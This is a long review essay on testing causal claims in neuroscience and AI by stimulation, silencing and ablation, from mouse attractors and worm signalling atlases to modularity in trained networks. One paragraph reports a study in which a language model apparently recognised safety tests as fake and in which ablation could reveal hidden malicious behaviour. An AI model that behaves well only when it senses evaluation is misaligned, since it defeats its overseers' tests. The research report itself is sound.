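Vinograd and colleagues conclude that the attractor reflects the dynamics of the VMHvl itself. The evidence is good but incomplete, because one neuron may influence another indirectly. If the stimulated neurons excited another brain area that in turn excited the VMHvl, that loop would also make the effect of the stimulation persist.

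They used a simulation of 1,000 neurons to investigate what kind of connections could sustain activity for so long. In a network with only excitatory connections, the time constant of the network is

τₙ = τₛ / |1 − λₘₐₓ|,

where τₛ is how long the effect of a synapse lasts and λₘₐₓ, the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix, measures how strongly activity feeds back on itself. Suppose the network has to hold activity for 100 seconds. With fast synapses that last 0.1 seconds, λₘₐₓ would have to be 0.999, and at 0.998 the time constant would already fall to 50 seconds. With slow synapses that last 20 seconds, λₘₐₓ = 0.8 is enough, and an error of 0.001 makes almost no difference. The simulations matched the measured density of connections only when the researchers combined slow synapses with strong inhibition. This suggests that slow chemical signals such as neuropeptides help to maintain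 the attractor, though the simulation can't identify which ones.

Stimulating the neurons did not visibly change the mice's behaviour, so the causal evidence is only about how the activity evolves. The claim that this activity encodes an aggressive state still depends on its correlations with aggression.

In *Cell-type-specific population dynamics of diverse reward computations*, Sylwestrak, Jo and colleagues (2022) did find that silencing neurons thought to form another line attractor affected behaviour. These neurons are of one genetic type in the habenula, a small structure deep in the brain, and their activity rises as a mouse collects rewards. The researchers trained mice to choose between two spouts, one giving a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and switched the two without warning. Silencing the neurons for two seconds after a rewarded lick made the mice worse at adapting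 to the switches. This shows that the choices depend on these neurons, but not that the neurons store the reward history on a line, because silencing them would have the same effect if they stored it in some other form.

A more specific test would change activity along the proposed dimension and measure behaviour at the same time. *Striatal ensembles specify and control granular forelimb actions* (2025) takes this approach in the striatum, a region involved in movement. The researchers trained a decoder to tell pushes from pulls and selected the neurons with the largest weights for each. They then stimulated those neurons while the animal was pushing or pulling, to test whether the neurons that best predict an action also affect it.

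### A line attractor that comes and goes

In a companion study, *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) recorded from the same region in 15 freely mating female mice. The fitted models again had one slow dimension, with an average time constant of 111 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the next slowest. Activity along the slow dimension rose over successive bouts of mating and peaked just before the male ejaculated.

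In three females, the researchers briefly silenced neurons in the region with light. This pushed the state off the line, and when the light went off, the state returned to the nearest resting point on the line. The same happened when they silenced the neurons while the state was at other positions along the line. The researchers fitted a model without data from the silencing or the following 20 seconds, and it predicted the paths back, which is much harder than fitting them afterwards.

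This test is less specific than the one in males, because the researchers didn't choose neurons by their role in the model. The male was also still present, so signals from him could have helped restore the activity. To find out whether the activity needed continued contact, Liu and colleagues activated neurons in the male's hypothalamus, which made him defensive. He stopped mating for one to five minutes, compared with natural pauses of about 14 seconds. Activity along the slow dimension in the female stayed high for minutes.

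The line attractor was present only on days when a female was receptive to mating. Liu and colleagues scored it as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the longest time constant to the second longest. In four females the score averaged 1.9 on receptive days, so the slowest dimension was nearly four times as slow as the next. On unreceptive days it averaged 0.05, so the two were almost equally slow. Removing the ovaries also abolished the attractor, and hormone injections restored it. Someone who recorded on a single day could therefore wrongly conclude that these neurons always have a line attractor, or that they never do.

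### Two models of prefrontal cortex

Interventions can also distinguish between models that fit the same recordings equally well, if the models predict different effects. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) worked out such predictions for a decision task in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*. Monkeys watched coloured, moving dots for 750 milliseconds. Depending on a cue, they had to report either the main colour or the main direction of motion and ignore the other.

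The researchers fitted linear dynamical systems to existing recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. In one class of model, the cue changed the internal dynamics, A, so the prefrontal cortex processed the same inputs differently. In the other, A stayed the same and the cue changed B, which determines how inputs enter the prefrontal cortex. The two classes predicted left-out task conditions equally well. A model in which neither A nor B could change did much worse, so the recordings ruled it out.

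The equal fit is surprising because earlier analyses had made changing inputs seem unlikely. In the monkey analysed in most detail, small changes in input were enough. The motion input was 38% weaker on average when motion was irrelevant, and the colour input was 22% weaker when colour was irrelevant. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues also fitted both classes to an artificial network trained on the task and designed so that its inputs did not change with the cue. Both classes again fitted equally well, although the incorrect class, with changing inputs, had suspicious features, including a very large number of dimensions.

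The models differ in what happens after a push. When A can change, the fitted dynamics often amplify a push before it fades. This can happen even in a stable system, as in

x₁(t + 1) = 0.5x₁(t) + 2x₂(t) and x₂(t + 1) = 0.5x₂(t).

If we start from (0, 1), the state moves to (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25), then (1.5, 0.125), and continues to decay toward zero. Its length roughly doubles in the first step, then shrinks. Without the 2x₂ term, the length would halve at every step.

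Soldado-Magraner and colleagues simulated pushes along the 20 directions in which the recorded activity varied most. Across 100 fits of each class, pushes along several directions grew in the models with a changing A but faded in those with a fixed A. Models in which both A and B could change fitted the recordings just as well, and their responses fell in between. An experiment might therefore show how much each mechanism contributes, even if both are at work.

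These pushes were only simulated. The real experiment would be difficult because each direction is a combination of many neurons. Shenoy and Kao point out that moving activity along a chosen direction generally requires exciting some neurons and inhibiting others with millisecond timing. Briefly removing the motion or colour signal from the dots would be much easier, but the models' predictions for that experiment differ only slightly.

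A cruder stimulus can sometimes help to separate an area's own dynamics from its inputs. *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1* (2026) used a network model to show that circuits within V1 could shape its movement-related activity, but this did not show that they do so in the brain. The researchers therefore stimulated motor and touch areas with light while recording from V1. They reasoned that if V1's own circuits impose the usual pattern, even an input without the structure of a real movement should produce activity within V1's usual manifold.

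### Driving neurons with synthetic images

Neuroscientists can also control neurons by changing what an animal sees. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, Grujičić and Illari analyse a 2019 example by Bashivan and colleagues, who built an encoding model that predicted responses at sites in macaque V4 from the units of an image-recognition network. They then used the model to generate artificial images for particular sites. Some images were meant to drive a site beyond its highest response to natural pictures, and others to activate one site while keeping the other recorded sites quiet. The images drove the targeted sites as intended.

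This is a harder test of an encoding model than predicting responses to more photographs, because the images differ from those used to fit the model. It also establishes a causal relation, but only from the image to the neuron. Grujičić and Illari object that the experiment didn't trace the effects further, to later brain areas or to the monkey's behaviour, so it doesn't show what the V4 neurons contribute to recognising objects. They also doubt that responses above the normal range reveal how the neurons usually work.

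### When silencing misleads

An animal can lose an ability when researchers silence a brain region even if that region doesn't produce the ability. *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, in Scientific American, describes experiments by Ölveczky and colleagues that show this. Injecting muscimol into the motor cortex of rats or manipulating the area optogenetically impaired a lever-pressing skill they had learned, but rats with permanent lesions there recovered the skill without further training. Similarly, temporarily silencing a region called Nif in zebra finches severely degraded their courtship song, but birds with permanent lesions of Nif regained theirs.

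In the finches, Nif sends signals to HVC, a region that controls song, and suddenly silencing Nif disrupted HVC as well. After a permanent lesion of Nif, HVC recovered within days, and the song recovered in parallel. The temporary silencing had therefore impaired the song at least partly by disrupting HVC, which could learn to function without Nif. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, who wasn't involved in the work, said in The Scientist's *Complications of Brain Manipulations* that such effects at a distance were to be expected but nobody had shown them so explicitly.

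In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences* (2025), researchers aimed 200-millisecond pulses of light at the ends of Nif's fibres in HVC while four finches sang. Light changed HVC's firing in anaesthetised birds, but the pulses had no detectable effect on the accuracy or sound quality of the song. Because the pulses were brief and targeted only the fibres' endings, this result is compatible with the damage to song caused by silencing Nif itself.

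Permanent lesions can give the wrong answer. An animal may recover because it never needed the region or because the rest of its brain has adapted. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* (2023) permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in the HVC of adult songbirds. The birds' song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then became very similar to the original. Even then, some of HVC's activity remained abnormal while the birds were at rest in the dark, so the recovery of a behaviour doesn't show that the circuit works as it did before.

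Other regions can also take over when one is removed. *Methods matter* (2018) gives the example of the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both help to control rapid eye movements. Both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that drive these movements, and stimulating either region triggers a rapid eye movement. Permanently removing one region causes only a temporary impairment, but removing both causes a lasting one. This resembles the two-unit system with y = max(h1, h2), except that the brain needs time to compensate. Artificial networks can also compensate for the loss of a part.

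Each hemisphere may also serve as a backup for the other. *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* (Li, Daie and colleagues, 2016) studied the activity that precedes a movement in mice. Models that sustain such activity through strong feedback can be fragile, as the example with λₘₐₓ = 0.999 shows. Yet the preparatory activity was robust when the researchers silenced a large part of the premotor cortex on one side. The intact side could have supplied the missing information, so this result doesn't establish that the silenced side restored its activity by itself. Silencing one side tests whether a single hemisphere is enough for planning, but an experimenter has to silence both to find out whether planning needs the premotor cortex at all.

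## Maps of causal influence between neurons compared with wiring and correlation

Stimulating a few chosen neurons shows what they influence. Researchers could in principle do this for every neuron in a nervous system, and in the head of one small worm they have tested most of the possible pairs of neurons. These measurements can be used to check maps based on wiring or correlated activity.

### Three kinds of connectivity

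Anatomical connectivity is the physical wiring between neurons, and a complete map of it is called a connectome. Functional connectivity is a statistical association between the activity of two neurons, usually a correlation. Effective connectivity is causal influence, or how much altering one neuron's activity changes another's. Biswas and Shlizerman (2022), in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*, draw much the same distinctions but call the last kind "causal functional connectivity".

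Some researchers use "effective connection" only for direct influence, while others also include influence that passes through other neurons. If neuron A excites X and X excites B, A has an effective connection to B only in the wider sense.

To see how the three kinds can differ, suppose that neuron C sends signals to A and B, which aren't connected to each other:

A = C + noise and B = C + noise.

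If C and the two independent noises each have a variance of 1, the maps contain:

| | C and A | C and B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapse | from C to A | from C to B | none |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Change in the second neuron if we raise the first by 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who recorded only A and B would find a correlation of 0.5. If they also recorded C, they could calculate the partial correlation between A and B, which is 0 here. This is the correlation that remains after subtracting from each the value that a linear regression on C predicts.

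However, partial correlations can also create false links. Suppose A and B are independent and both send signals to C, so that C = A + B + noise. The correlation between A and B is 0, but their partial correlation given C is −0.5, because at any fixed value of C, a higher A tends to go with a lower B. To decide whether to subtract C, we need to know the direction of its connections, which is part of what we wanted to find out.

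These errors carry over to modules. Researchers often look for modules by calculating the correlation between every pair of neurons and clustering the results. One clustering method, the stochastic block model, assumes that each neuron belongs to a hidden group and that the chance of a link between two neurons depends only on their groups. It searches for the grouping that makes the observed links most probable. A hundred unconnected neurons that all receive the same input could form a clear module because their activity would be correlated.

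### Inferring influence from recordings

In Granger causality analysis, neuron A "Granger-causes" neuron B if A's past activity improves predictions of B beyond what the past activity of B and the other recorded neurons provides. The usual version assumes that relationships are linear and stay the same throughout the recording, and that the sampling is fast enough to capture the delays. Interpreting the result causally also requires that no unrecorded neuron affects both A and B. If a signal from neuron C reaches A after one time step and B after two, A's past will help predict B even if A does not affect B, unless the analysis includes C.

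Dynamic causal modelling uses equations for how a few brain regions influence one another and respond to known inputs, such as pictures on a screen. Further equations describe how this activity produces the measured signal. Researchers fit several versions with different connections and compare how well each explains the data, with a penalty for complexity. This assumes that the equations have roughly the right form and that at least one version is close to the truth. If every version leaves out a region that drives both A and B, the best one may well include a link from A to B even if none exists.

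Recording every neuron would not remove all of these errors. Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found that even sophisticated methods with unlimited data from every cell are biased towards inferring connections between highly correlated neurons that are not connected. The bias arises when the model used for inference doesn't match the network's true dynamics, which is unavoidable with real brains. It is a particular concern in strongly recurrent networks, where neurons influence one another in loops and many of them are highly correlated.

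A simpler case without loops shows how a mismatch can do this. Suppose C affects A and B through the same curve, so that each equals C³ plus a little independent noise, and a researcher records all three neurons but assumes that every relationship is linear. However much data the researcher collects, a regression of B on A and C will give nearly all the weight to A, although A doesn't affect B, because a linear function of A predicts C³ much better than a linear function of C does.

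Das and Fiete suggest that it might help to push the circuit far from its usual state with a simple input that suppresses activity, though this is itself an intervention. Medical Xpress (2020) quotes their conclusion that, with enough data collected this way, even simple correlations could give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to a circuit at equilibrium.

### Stimulating a worm's neurons one at a time

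In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues measured influence directly in a roundworm with 302 neurons and a well-mapped connectome. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and contain a fluorescent indicator of calcium, which tracks activity. They used coloured markers to identify the same neuron in different animals.

Each worm was awake but immobilized. Every 30 seconds, the researchers used optogenetics to stimulate one neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and imaged the responses of the other neurons in the head. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. They tested each of these pairs between 1 and 59 times.

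In 1,310 pairs (about 6%), the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Randi and colleagues call these "functional connections", but they are effective connections in the wider sense, because the signal could have taken any path. A separate test identified pairs in which the second neuron reliably did not respond. Many pairs passed neither test, so the other 94% cannot all be assumed to be unconnected.

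The wiring was only a rough guide to these responses. Directly connected neurons were more likely to influence each other than neurons several steps apart, but many directly connected pairs reliably showed no response. Since signals can also travel indirectly, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network. They set the strength of each connection from synapse counts and used gene expression to estimate whether it was excitatory or inhibitory. Pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but R² across all pairs was below 0, so the predictions were less accurate than assigning every pair the average response.

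When the researchers fitted the simulation's connection strengths and signs to the measurements without allowing any new connections, agreement improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths and signs explained only part of the mismatch. One missing factor was extrasynaptic signalling, in which neurons release chemicals that diffuse to other cells without crossing a synapse. In 18 mutant worms with a defect in this kind of release, the responses matched the wiring somewhat better. Stimulating a neuron called RID in ordinary worms strongly activated three types of neuron that the wiring model predicted would not respond, and in the mutants these responses were weaker or absent. The researchers found 53 pairs of neurons that had an effective connection in ordinary worms and reliably had none in the mutants.

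Some of the disagreement may still come from the simulation's assumptions about timing and other properties of neurons. The engineered worms were also much less active than ordinary ones, so their signalling may not be entirely normal.

The study used the atlas to predict correlations in the spontaneous activity of worms without the light-sensitive proteins. Synapse counts predicted these correlations poorly, and the wiring simulation did somewhat better. A simulation based on the measured responses predicted them best, especially when the researchers drove only six neurons in it. They chose the six that gave the best predictions, so that part of the improvement is less impressive. The study didn't test how well correlations predict responses to stimulation. Its results also don't mean that the atlas could be worked out from the correlations, since different patterns of influence can produce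 the same correlations.

### Modules from the atlas and from a simulation

In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024) used a stochastic block model to find modules in the atlas and, separately, in the wiring of the same 188 head neurons. They found 6 modules in the atlas and 20 in the wiring. The two groupings had an adjusted Rand score of 0.105, where identical groupings score 1 and random ones about 0. The score fell further when the researchers forced both networks to have the same number of modules. The wiring still had more modules when they made the two networks equally dense.

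The exception was the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, which has only two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system. Of the 17 neurons in one atlas module, 15 belong to the pharyngeal module in the wiring. This suggests that anatomy predicts atlas modules well for extremely isolated groups of neurons but poorly for others.

Some of the mismatch may be noise. In the wiring, the left and right neurons of a matching pair were 38 times as likely to be in the same module as in different ones, but in the atlas they were only twice as likely. The two sides might signal differently, but the atlas also misses weak and rarely tested influences, which could put a pair in different modules by chance.

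In *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026) derived a third set of modules by using the connectome to simulate the 279 neurons outside the pharynx. They applied a constant current to one neuron at a time and kept the 163 cases in which the network began to oscillate. In each case, they sorted the neurons into six groups based on the correlations between their voltages. They then clustered the neurons by how often each pair had been in the same group.

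Sar and colleagues call their modules "meaningfully different" from those in the atlas, but say that a direct comparison isn't feasible because the two studies cover different neurons. For example, only 8 of the 24 neurons in their forward-movement circuit are among the 188 in the atlas analysis. Dvali and colleagues' published lists place those 8 in three modules, while the simulation's most common grouping puts 22 of the 24 in a single module. Both studies have six modules, but this isn't evidence of agreement because Sar and colleagues fixed their number at six.

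There is good reason to expect the methods to give different results. The simulation leaves out extrasynaptic signalling but includes gap junctions, direct electrical links that pull the voltages of connected neurons together, so neurons that share them tend to end up in the same module. Although Sar and colleagues stimulated neurons, they defined the modules by correlations among the responses. Two neurons that both respond to the stimulated one can correlate without influencing each other, like A and B in the common-input example. The atlas instead links the stimulated neuron to the neurons that respond.

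### Using a laser to estimate direct effects

The atlas doesn't separate direct influences from indirect ones. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to estimate direct effects in the fruit fly. The paper uses "effectome" to mean a causal model of how strongly each neuron affects every other.

They treat stimulation as an instrumental variable, a statistical device for estimating a causal effect when something unobserved affects both the cause and the outcome. Suppose a laser delivers a random signal L to neuron A, while C affects both A and B:

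A = C + L + noise and B = C + βA + noise.

We want to know β, the direct effect of A on B. If C, L and the noises are independent with a variance of 1, an ordinary regression of B on A gives β + 1/3, however much data we collect. The extra third comes from C. The instrumental-variable estimate is

covariance of L and B / covariance of L and A = β.

C drops out because the laser signal is unrelated to it. The method requires the laser to affect B only through A. If stray light also raised B by 0.2 for each unit of L, the estimate would be β + 0.2.

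A fly's brain has more than 100,000 neurons, so there are over 10 billion possible effects of one neuron on another, far too many to estimate individually without prior information. But only about 0.01% of pairs share a synapse, so Pospisil and colleagues use the wiring diagram as a Bayesian prior, a starting estimate that the data can revise. They expect each effect to be proportional to the number of synapses, positive for excitatory connections and negative for inhibitory ones. The prior is strongest for unconnected pairs, whose expected effect is 0, but enough data can still override it.

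In simulations of the whole fly brain, adding a prior based on the wiring diagram reduced the error at least tenfold for the same amount of data. However, the simulated effects were a distorted version of the same diagram, so the test favoured this prior. If extrasynaptic signals matter in flies as they do in the worm, the prior would slow the discovery of effects like those of the worm neuron RID.

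Pospisil and colleagues also used the wiring to suggest which neurons to test first. Their model is a linear dynamical system without inputs, and its dynamics matrix, W, contains the effects between neurons. Some patterns of activity, the eigenvectors of W, are only multiplied by a factor λ at each step. Patterns with a large λ last longest and should have the largest total effect on the brain. The strongest patterns involved relatively few neurons, so experimenters could realistically stimulate and image them. One pattern matched a circuit that others had proposed for comparing opposite directions of motion. But there are many such patterns, and the 1,000th still had a λ about a tenth of the first pattern's.

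### Checking simulated flies against living ones

With a connectome, researchers can also silence or activate neurons in a simulation and then try the same thing in an animal. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* describes a simulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons. Each one adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. When the researchers activated sugar- or water-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to tastes and which ones the fly needs to start feeding. They also activated neurons in the brain's feeding region to predict which ones make motor neurons fire, and confirmed these predictions with optogenetics and behavioural tests.

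Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, review several other cases. One model of the fly's visual system predicted that neurons need recurrent connections to respond selectively to hue, and genetically disrupting those connections in adult flies confirmed the prediction. Other models predicted two ways that neurons stop a fly from walking, and experiments supported both. Some neurons inhibit the brain's commands to walk, while others act as a brake in the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

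These successes are compatible with the poor results in the worm. Randi and colleagues scored predictions of response size across all pairs, while the fly researchers usually tested a few strong predictions about which neurons matter. Even in the worm, pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger real ones. Kyllmann and Keesey point out that synapse counts only roughly indicate functional strength, that researchers have to infer whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory, and that the wiring diagram doesn't show how an animal's state changes its circuits. A successful prediction therefore supports the wiring diagram together with the assumptions researchers add to it.

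A model can also predict a neuron's effect correctly even if the mechanism it proposes is wrong. In one reviewed study, a model of the male fly's nerve cord predicted that a previously untested neuron type, DNb08, would drive rhythm-generating neurons. When researchers activated DNb08 in living flies, the legs moved rhythmically, in a pattern different from walking. This confirms that activating DNb08 can produce a rhythm, but researchers would have to silence the predicted neurons while activating DNb08 to find out whether those neurons generate it.

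## Removing parts of artificial networks to test for functional modules

Researchers can silence exactly the units they choose in an artificial network, restore them, and then silence a different set, so they can test directly for functional modules.

### Double dissociation

Suppose removing part P of a network lowers its accuracy on task A from 90% to 60% but leaves its accuracy on task B at 90%. P might be specialised for A, or A might be the more fragile task, which removing almost any part would impair first. If removing another part, Q, impairs B and spares A, fragility can't explain both results. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call this pattern, known as a double dissociation, the gold standard for modularity in neuroscience, but point out that researchers usually measure selectivity instead.

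A unit's selectivity is sometimes a good guide to how much it affects the output. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) cites work by Bau and colleagues in which ablating a few units aligned with one class strongly impaired performance on that class. In general, though, a unit's effect depends on how the rest of the network uses its activity. If y = 0.01·h1 + 100·h2, a small amount of activity in h2 can affect y more than a large change in h1.

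### Dividing the output among units

*Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* (Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) compared units' activity with their causal contributions in a small recurrent network. Removing units one at a time can miss a unit's contribution when others can take over its role, so the study used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what a group produces among its members. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in output when it joins the network, taken over all possible orders in which the units could join one by one.

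In the two-unit system with y = max(h1, h2), when the stimulus is on, whichever unit is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, although removing either one alone would not change the output. If y = h1 instead, the Shapley values are 1 for h1 and 0 for h2. In both cases, the values add up to the output.

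Fakhar and colleagues trained a 36-unit network to continue a chaotic time series, changing only its readout weights. The units can form about 69 billion different groups, so the researchers estimated the values from a sample of orders, with a separate value for each moment in time. One unit's activity stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution to the output was large. Activity and contribution were positively correlated for some units and negatively correlated or unrelated for others, even when the units' activity looked very similar. The readout weights explained part of this. The activity of the unit with the largest weight varied little, but its contribution varied a lot, and the opposite was true of the unit with the smallest weight.

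Some of the gap may come from the task. The network receives its own output as feedback, and small disturbances grow in a chaotic series, so removing even a minor unit could eventually change the whole output. But Fakhar and colleagues also found a gap in a second network that produced sine waves, where the exact course of the series didn't matter.

Shapley values have limitations too. Many of the sampled groups lack a large share of the units, so the values partly describe heavily damaged networks. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* points out that a Shapley value measures how much a unit contributes but not what it computes.

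### Modules that don't follow the units

A network can be modular even if none of its units is specialised. For example, a layer might have two units, h1 and h2, and feed two functions. Function A reads the direction (1, 1), so it receives a = h1 + h2. Function B reads the direction (1, −1), so it receives b = h1 − h2. Each unit carries both signals, since h1 = (a + b)/2 and h2 = (a − b)/2.

| What we remove | What A receives | What B receives |
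|---|---|---|
| Nothing | a | b |
| Unit h1 | (a − b)/2 | (b − a)/2 |
| Unit h2 | (a + b)/2 | (a + b)/2 |
| Direction (1, 1) | 0 | b |
| Direction (1, −1) | a | 0 |

Removing either unit halves both signals and mixes them, but removing one of the two directions eliminates one function and leaves the other intact. Someone who removed only single units would wrongly conclude that the layer has no modules.

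The two directions don't have to be perpendicular. Suppose instead that A reads a = h1 and B reads b = h1 + h2. Setting h1 to 0 abolishes A, but it also subtracts a from B's signal. To spare B, we have to add a to h2, which keeps the sum at b.

Saha and colleagues turned these possibilities into three levels of modularity. At each level, they look for a matrix Q that rewrites the activations h as z = Qh, so that one block of coordinates serves function A, another serves function B, and the rest form a residual. The levels differ in what Q may do:

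- A permutation can only reorder the units, so it tests whether separate sets of units serve the two functions.
- An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activations, which is enough for the example in the table.
- An invertible matrix can stretch and shear them as well, within a limit on how unevenly it stretches different directions.

They tested recurrent networks of 256 units, each trained on eleven tasks. In a task called Anti, the network reports the direction opposite to a stimulus. In DM1, it reports the stronger of two stimuli. The researchers trained Q so that a linear readout could perform Anti from the first block alone and DM1 from the second block alone. They then ran the network on new trials, setting one block to zero at every time step, and calculated a double dissociation index:

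DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0).

Here Δˢᵉˡ is the drop in accuracy on the task an ablation targets, and Δᶜᵒˡ is the collateral drop on the other task. The index is high only if both ablations are selective.

Some networks used the softplus activation function, whose values are always positive, and others used tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1. For Anti and DM1, the scores were:

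| | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The unit-level scores come from sorting units by whether their activity varied more during Anti or during DM1. When the researchers trained a permutation to find better sets, the tanh score rose only to 0.08. Yang and colleagues had concluded in 2019 that tanh networks lack modular structure because few of their units are specialised. The orthogonal and invertible scores suggest that this conclusion holds only for single units. (Invertible matrices include all rotations, so the small drop from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from imperfect training of Q.)

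Separating two readouts in a single step is not evidence of modularity, because an invertible matrix can separate any two readouts that point in different directions. In a recurrent network, however, the altered activity feeds into the next step, so the ablation must also spare everything the network computes on the way to its answer. The method can also fail, as it did when the researchers paired DM1 with either of two harder tasks that use the same comparison of stimuli. The best invertible matrices for these pairs scored at most 0.052.

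In another experiment, tanh networks judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue. Their average accuracies were:

| | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace removed | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace removed | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual removed | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The average targeted drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the average collateral drops are 3.6 and 2.6, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is stronger than it looks, because a network that guesses between two answers is still right half the time, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37. Permutations, rotations, random matrices with the same amount of stretching, and matrices trained on shuffled targets all scored near zero. But the separation is incomplete, because both tasks also depend on the residual.

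The same networks show that a direction can predict a signal well even when accuracy barely depends on it. The researchers used linear regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and another for colour. Both directions predicted well (R² of 0.77 and 0.76), but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

Saha and colleagues also write in their abstract that content and style in vision models, and syntax and semantics in language models, dissociate "under subspace ablation", but their methods and appendices describe ablations only for the recurrent networks. For the vision and language models, they used retrieval tests, which measure whether an input's nearest neighbours in each subspace share the property that subspace is meant to encode. In Swin-Base, a vision transformer, nearest neighbours in the style subspace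 were more likely to share an image's style than those in the content subspace, by a factor of 16 when Q was invertible, 7 when it was a rotation and 1.1 when it was a permutation.

Language models showed a similar pattern, while ResNets, a family of image-recognition networks, showed almost no separation. The separation disappeared in Swin-Base when the labels were shuffled, so it isn't an artifact of the method. These results are good evidence that the two kinds of information are separable, but they don't establish that the models use them separately. Saha and colleagues suggest testing this by removing the content subspace and checking whether object recognition suffers while texture judgements don't.

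### Language-selective units

Neuroscientists locate a person's language network by comparing brain activity for sentences with activity for strings of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the same procedure to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then ranked its units by how reliably they responded more to the sentences. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, the top 1% is about 1,300 units.

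This ranking measures only selectivity, so they also ablated the top-ranked units in ten models. Removing the top 0.125% of units caused a clear drop on three language benchmarks (an average effect of 0.8 standard deviations), while removing the same number of random units had little effect (0.1). With the top 1% removed, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool", but with random units removed, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog".

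These units clearly matter more for language than most others. To show that they form a language module, the researchers would also need to find abilities that survive without them. In people, damage confined to the language areas can leave arithmetic, general reasoning and the understanding of other people's beliefs largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that language models show no such dissociation, because a model that can't understand its input fails every task posed in words. Their comparison with random units controls for the number of units removed, but not for how active those units normally are. If the selective units are unusually active, removing them may disturb the model more for that reason alone.

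Searches for other modules gave mixed results. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for units that respond more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic, and ablating these units affected performance on mathematical problems as expected in three of ten models. They also looked for units that respond more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs, and found specialised units in four of ten models. They used only ten stories of each type, which is enough to locate the corresponding network in a brain but may be too few to pick out the right units from more than 100,000.

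### A workspace in language models

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for a part of a language model that acts as a "global workspace". In the neuroscientific theory of that name, many specialised processes run separately in the brain, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace that many of them can read. The researchers take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

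Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates for each layer ℓ

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

J_ℓ describes how a tiny change in layer ℓ's activations affects the final layer's activations, at the same position in the text or a later one, averaged over positions and a thousand prompts. Combining J_ℓ with the model's last step, which scores each token, gives every token a direction in layer ℓ. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say the token now or later. The J-space contains the activations formed by adding together a few of these directions.

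Many of the findings come from observation. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens gave high scores to "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The readings were mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers and matched the next word in the last few. The lens is built from the calculated effects of small changes, but reading one prompt's activations through it can't establish that the concepts it picks out affect what the model does on that prompt.

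The researchers therefore also suppressed the J-space. The model still wrote fluently, parsed its input and made many automatic inferences, but it did worse at more complex internal reasoning. In some safety tests, the lens picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model recognised the test. Ablating those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even without interruptions, and ablating the representations that this training had added to the J-space largely reversed the improvement.

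The suppression result is only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be an edit that impairs fluency but spares reasoning, which is hard to demonstrate when the model has to express its reasoning in text. Complex reasoning may also be more fragile than fluent writing, so the strength of the result depends on how the effects of suppression compare with those of equally large edits outside the J-space.

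The J-space also isn't a module at any of Saha and colleagues' three levels. A model's vocabulary has more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so the token directions may span the whole activation space. In that case, no linear map could give the J-space its own block of coordinates. The J-space's boundary depends on how many token directions a researcher allows to be active at once, and Gurnee and colleagues call this number somewhat arbitrary.

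### When the network compensates

A network with fixed weights can compensate for damage within a single run, because later layers respond to what earlier layers produce. Interpretability researchers call this self-repair. Such a network can't recover over several days, as songbirds do after a lesion.

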